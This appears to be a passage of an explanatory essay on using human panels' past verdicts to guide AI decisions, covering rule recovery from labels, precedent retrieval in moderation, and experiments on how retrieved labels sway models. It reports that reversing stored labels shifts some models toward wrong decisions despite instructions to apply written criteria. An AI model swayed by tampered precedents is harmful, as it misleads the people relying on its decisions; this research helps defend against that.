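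Holding back some verdicts for testing is especially important when there are few of them. Findeis and colleagues also made constitutions for two individual users from nine and twelve labels, which left too few for a separate test. If a company tried 400 rules on nine verdicts, and each rule was no better than a coin toss, there would be about a 54 per cent chance that at least one rule would match all nine. Even with 65 held-back verdicts, a score of 66 per cent has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points.

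The score also depends on which model applies the rule. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when given the same constitutions for the reversed labels. A low score could therefore mean that the company has recovered the wrong rule, or that its grader can't follow the right one.

A rule that passes all these tests may still not be the panel's reason. Suppose the billing panel cares only about approval, but the agents with approval are also the only ones with a backup. The rule "Clear agents with a backup" will then match every verdict, including the ones held back, because those come from the same file. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit equally well and that their method can't show which one the annotators used. In one dataset, some recovered constitutions included a rule to prefer verbose or redundant answers. The annotators probably didn't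 intend this, but a model trained on their labels could still learn to write such answers.

To separate the effect of approval from that of backups, the company needs a case with only one of them. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining the preferences of reward models, looks for features that a small edit can add or remove, such as unnecessary length or a confident tone. The company could test its panel the same way by removing the backup from an old log, changing nothing else, and resubmitting it. If the verdict changes, the backup mattered to the people who judged the edited log, though it may not have mattered to the original panel if the members are different. A feature can also influence a verdict without being a reason that anyone would defend, as the irrelevant stimulus did with Liu's judges.

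Sometimes a company has written principles and wants to know whether its labellers follow them. Buyl and colleagues took two public datasets about harmful responses and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles. In some pairs, GPT-4o judged that one response better followed at least one principle and the other better followed none. Human annotators chose the second response in 28.9 per cent of these pairs in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4 per cent in one from Peking University.

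Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. They took the 21 principles from another project, so an annotator who went against them may have been following a sensible rule that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o could also have misjudged which response a principle favoured. When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but that was largely because it was agreeing with its own earlier answers.

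The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs of responses, and an annotator's choices in those pairs show how they rank the principles. On Anthropic's dataset, two reward models trained on the human labels ranked the principles much as the annotators did, putting 14 and 21 per cent of all pairs of principles in the opposite order. The language models trained with those reward models put 71 and 44 per cent in the opposite order, about the same as before that training. Little of the annotators' ranking therefore passed from the reward models to the language models that talk to users. The researchers measured this by asking the language models to compare responses, and the responses the models write themselves might follow the human ranking more closely. A company that recovers a rule from its panel's verdicts still has to test whether the agent it trained on them follows that rule.

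## How models decide when shown past verdicts

A company can also show its model the panel's past verdicts when a new case arrives, without training the model on them. A search program finds the most similar cases on file and adds them to the model's prompt, usually next to the written policy, before the model decides. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It makes mistakes easier to correct, because the company can fix a bad verdict by editing the file instead of retraining the model.

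In the simplest approach, the old verdicts alone decide the new case. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. A program summarizes each new post and finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000. Each one that is similar enough counts as one vote for its own label, and if none is, a person reviews the post. The library also holds a written rationale for every case, which auditors can read, but the rationales don't affect the vote.

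The system still works well when the policy changes. In one test, a new policy changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. Once the library had the new labels, the system's average recall (the share of posts in each category that it labelled correctly) fell only from 83.9 to 82.8 per cent, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6 to 65.6 per cent. But the system's accuracy depends on the quality of its library. Lu and colleagues warn that a common label can win votes just because it is common, which would be a problem for a panel that clears nine cases in ten.

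### The case for using past cases

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first posted in 2023) compared making decisions from past cases with making them from written guidelines. One task was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic a post was, from 1 to 5, as two groups of people with different experience of online abuse would rate it. Participants saw either the guidelines or the 15 most similar past cases with their outcomes. Those who saw past cases marked the ones that applied, and the most common outcome among the marked cases became the decision. GPT-4 Turbo went through the same steps.

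In four of the five groups, accuracy was higher with past cases than with guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for the model. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's personal conflicts and moderators remove little.

The participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the cases. In the four groups where cases had helped, these verdicts were no more accurate than those of people who had used the guidelines. Accuracy improved only when the cases a person had marked decided the outcome. People seem to have been good at recognizing a relevant precedent but no better at judging after reading it.

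"Accurate" here means matching what the moderators had done or the group's average rating, so the method scores well for reproducing existing practice, including any mistakes. Some samples were also very small, and the human result for the coronavirus community is based on ten comments.

A company still needs a file of cases worth retrieving. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build one. They tried it on legal advice, collecting 33 questions that people might put to an AI system and asking 20 legal experts what would change the right kind of answer. In one question, the owner of a mobile game company wanted a legal strategy, and the experts said it mattered where the company operated and whether minors played its games. GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one such detail at a time, and members of the public were to judge which answers were appropriate.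 Such a file would contain cases that ordinary records lack, where two plausible rules give different results. Feng and colleagues meant it to supplement written policies and left testing it on models to later work.

Caputo, who has since begun working with the same researchers, gives a more theoretical argument for using cases. A model told to do what is "good for humanity" has to work out what that means from how people use the words in its training data. Caputo proposes adding human decisions from many settings to show what each principle requires. For example, a model would better understand "agents must respect the user's authority" if it could also read the panel's decision on the billing merge.

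But Caputo doubts that cases are enough. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, and a list of outcomes doesn't show which of these matter. He considers it "impossible to fully predict how a model will extrapolate" from such a list. A developer could try to show every important distinction by example, but would need cases covering almost every possible situation. He recommends giving models both cases and ways of reasoning about them, and an unexplained verdict doesn't include that reasoning.

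Later tests comparing past cases with written rules have had mixed results. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models either the full written policy of the social network Bluesky or examples of its past moderation decisions. On randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with typical examples, on a scale where 1 means that it caught every violation and raised no false alarms.

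Models did much worse when shown the most similar past posts than when shown typical ones, because they flagged too many harmless posts. This may be because the examples included ten posts from each category of violation but only ten safe posts in total, so a harmless post would have appeared beside many similar posts that Bluesky had flagged. An AI company could create the same problem if it kept detailed files on its refusals and hardly any on its clearances.

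Cases may also work better with a short policy than with a long one. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that three open models gave fewer harmful answers with brief principles and illustrative cases than with long, detailed rules. But they shortened the rules and added the cases at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement.

### Changing the verdicts and the facts separately

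A past case can influence a model through its facts or through its recorded verdict. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these two influences in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties and similar claims from organizations including Airbnb, Apple and the US tax authority. They wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

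For each request, the researchers wrote near-copies with a few details changed. Under the policy, three of these deserved approval and three deserved denial. The model was then given the written criteria and one set of three near-copies, and decided the original request. Each near-copy was labeled "approve", labeled "deny" or left unlabeled. The model was always instructed to apply the written criteria to the facts.

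| What the three past cases deserved | Approvals with "deny" labels | Approvals with no labels | Approvals with "approve" labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Switching the recorded verdicts from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so the switch must have caused the increase.

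Yao and colleagues then tried adding a sentence to the instructions. In that run, the labels made a difference of 39.0 points with no added sentence, 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, and 29.1 points with a direct instruction not to rely on past decisions. A company therefore can't assume that a model will ignore old verdicts when told to.

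A careful reader of precedent would also do some of this. Under the result model, a panel that approved a weak request must also approve a stronger one. DeepSeek approved most often when near-copies that deserved denial were labeled "approve", and least often when near-copies that deserved approval were labeled "deny". Its error was treating those labels as authoritative when its instructions said to apply the written criteria, which the labels contradicted.

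### Why favourable cases can hurt a request

DeepSeek approved more requests when shown unlabelled cases that deserved denial (58.5 per cent) than when shown unlabelled cases that deserved approval (34.6 per cent), the opposite of what most people would expect.

One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The paraphrased policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs. When shown three unlabelled cases with stronger claims (a host who cancelled the day before, a winter stay without any hot water, and a stay with no running water), it denied the refund in all six runs and called the short showers a minor inconvenience.

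With three weak claims instead, it approved the refund every time. In one, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side. In another, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. In the third, the guests had complained three weeks after leaving and had no evidence.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may treat a feature that the stronger cases have and the request lacks as decisive, whether or not it is decisive under the policy. Or the stronger cases may raise the model's standard for approval, so that the request looks weaker by comparison. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

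Even correct precedents can mislead. DeepSeek approved 51.5 per cent of requests when it saw no past cases, but only 40.0 per cent when it saw three correctly labelled approvals. If the billing company showed its model three cases in which the panel cleared an agent that had asked for approval, made a backup and tested the change first, the model might become stricter with an agent that had taken only two of those precautions. The panel's rule would determine whether that was right.

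### Differences between models

The researchers repeated the experiment with six other models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies that differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call. The table gives the results in percentage points, with the first set before the second.

| Model | Switching labels from deny to approve | Replacing unlabelled weak cases with strong ones |
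| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39, +52 | −24, −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28, +31 | −22, −13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11, +23 | −27, −31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4, −4 | −19, −41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23, +36 | −20, −30 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4, +2 | −13, −25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3, −8 | −27, −41 |

Four of the seven models (DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna) followed the labels. Yao and colleagues detected no positive effect for the other three, including Opus and Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models they tested. Sol moved slightly away from the labels with the second set. An average near zero can result from changes in opposite directions. With the second set, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

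The facts affected all six added models with both sets. A company that upgraded to a larger model might find that the new model no longer copied old verdicts but was still swayed by whichever cases the search returned.

### When the stored verdicts are wrong

In these tests the researchers chose which past cases the model saw. In another test, they put all 780 near-copies in a store and used a keyword search to pick three for each request. When they reversed every stored label, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. They detected no shift for Opus or Sol.

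If the company then filed the model's decisions as new cases, a later search might return three cases that all stem from one careless verdict. The file should therefore record whether a person or a model made each decision, and which past cases the model was shown.

Correct labels didn't always help either. Three people who had not written the materials judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. Without past cases, Sol matched their consensus in 94.9 per cent of its decisions. When the search supplied correctly labelled cases, Sol's agreement with them fell by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's by 19.7. The policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests, so lower agreement does not necessarily mean the models made more mistakes.

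The researchers constructed these cases about consumer claims with an AI assistant. They chose requests that were close for DeepSeek, so the figures for the other models might differ on requests that were close for those models. The selection seems to matter less for DeepSeek. In further runs without past cases, 41 of the 65 requests were not so close, and the labels affected those about as much as the rest. Past verdicts would probably have much less influence on a request that was plainly hopeless.

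For panels, the experiment's most important limit is that the past cases included decisions but no reasons. The results show that verdicts alone can influence a model, but they can't show whether adding reasons to them would lead to better decisions.

### The missing test

The closest evidence on how models use precedents that give reasons comes from a simulated war crimes appeal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the statute, both sides' arguments and a summary of an earlier appeal ruling. In half the runs, that ruling required proof that a defendant's help was specifically directed at the crimes; in the other half, it required no such proof. GPT-4o followed the ruling it received significantly more often than chance, and how sympathetic the defendant seemed had no detectable effect. Among 31 US federal judges who had decided the same case, sympathy affected the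 outcome and precedent had no significant effect.

A later study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident, with the full text of the cases and statutes that the parties cited. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent for judges. Models can evidently apply a legal rule found in the materials they are given. But neither study included a version in which the model saw only the outcomes of the earlier cases, so neither measures how much the reasons given in those cases helped.

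A direct test of whether a model uses a panel's reasons would keep the facts and verdict of each past case the same and change only the stated reason. Suppose a panel cleared an agent that had both approval and a backup, and a new agent has approval but no backup. In one version the panel says it cleared the first agent because of the approval, in another because of the backup, and in a third it gives no reason. A model that uses reasons properly should clear the new agent much more often in the first version than in the second. The panel's stated reason would determine the right answer, so the test wouldn't rely on people's opinions about close calls.

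The test would also need a version with a neutral sentence of the same length, in case any extra text changes the model's decisions. Some of the past verdicts should be wrong but come with a plausible reason. Reasons might help a model notice that an old verdict contradicts the policy, but a well-written reason might also make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

This experiment would take little compute. The two labels, two kinds of near-copy and three kinds of text (none, neutral and a reason) would make 12 conditions. Running 65 requests six times in each condition would take 4,680 decisions per model, compared with the 2,730 that Yao and colleagues collected for each Claude and GPT model. Xiaohongshu could try a version on real cases, since its library already stores a rationale with every label.
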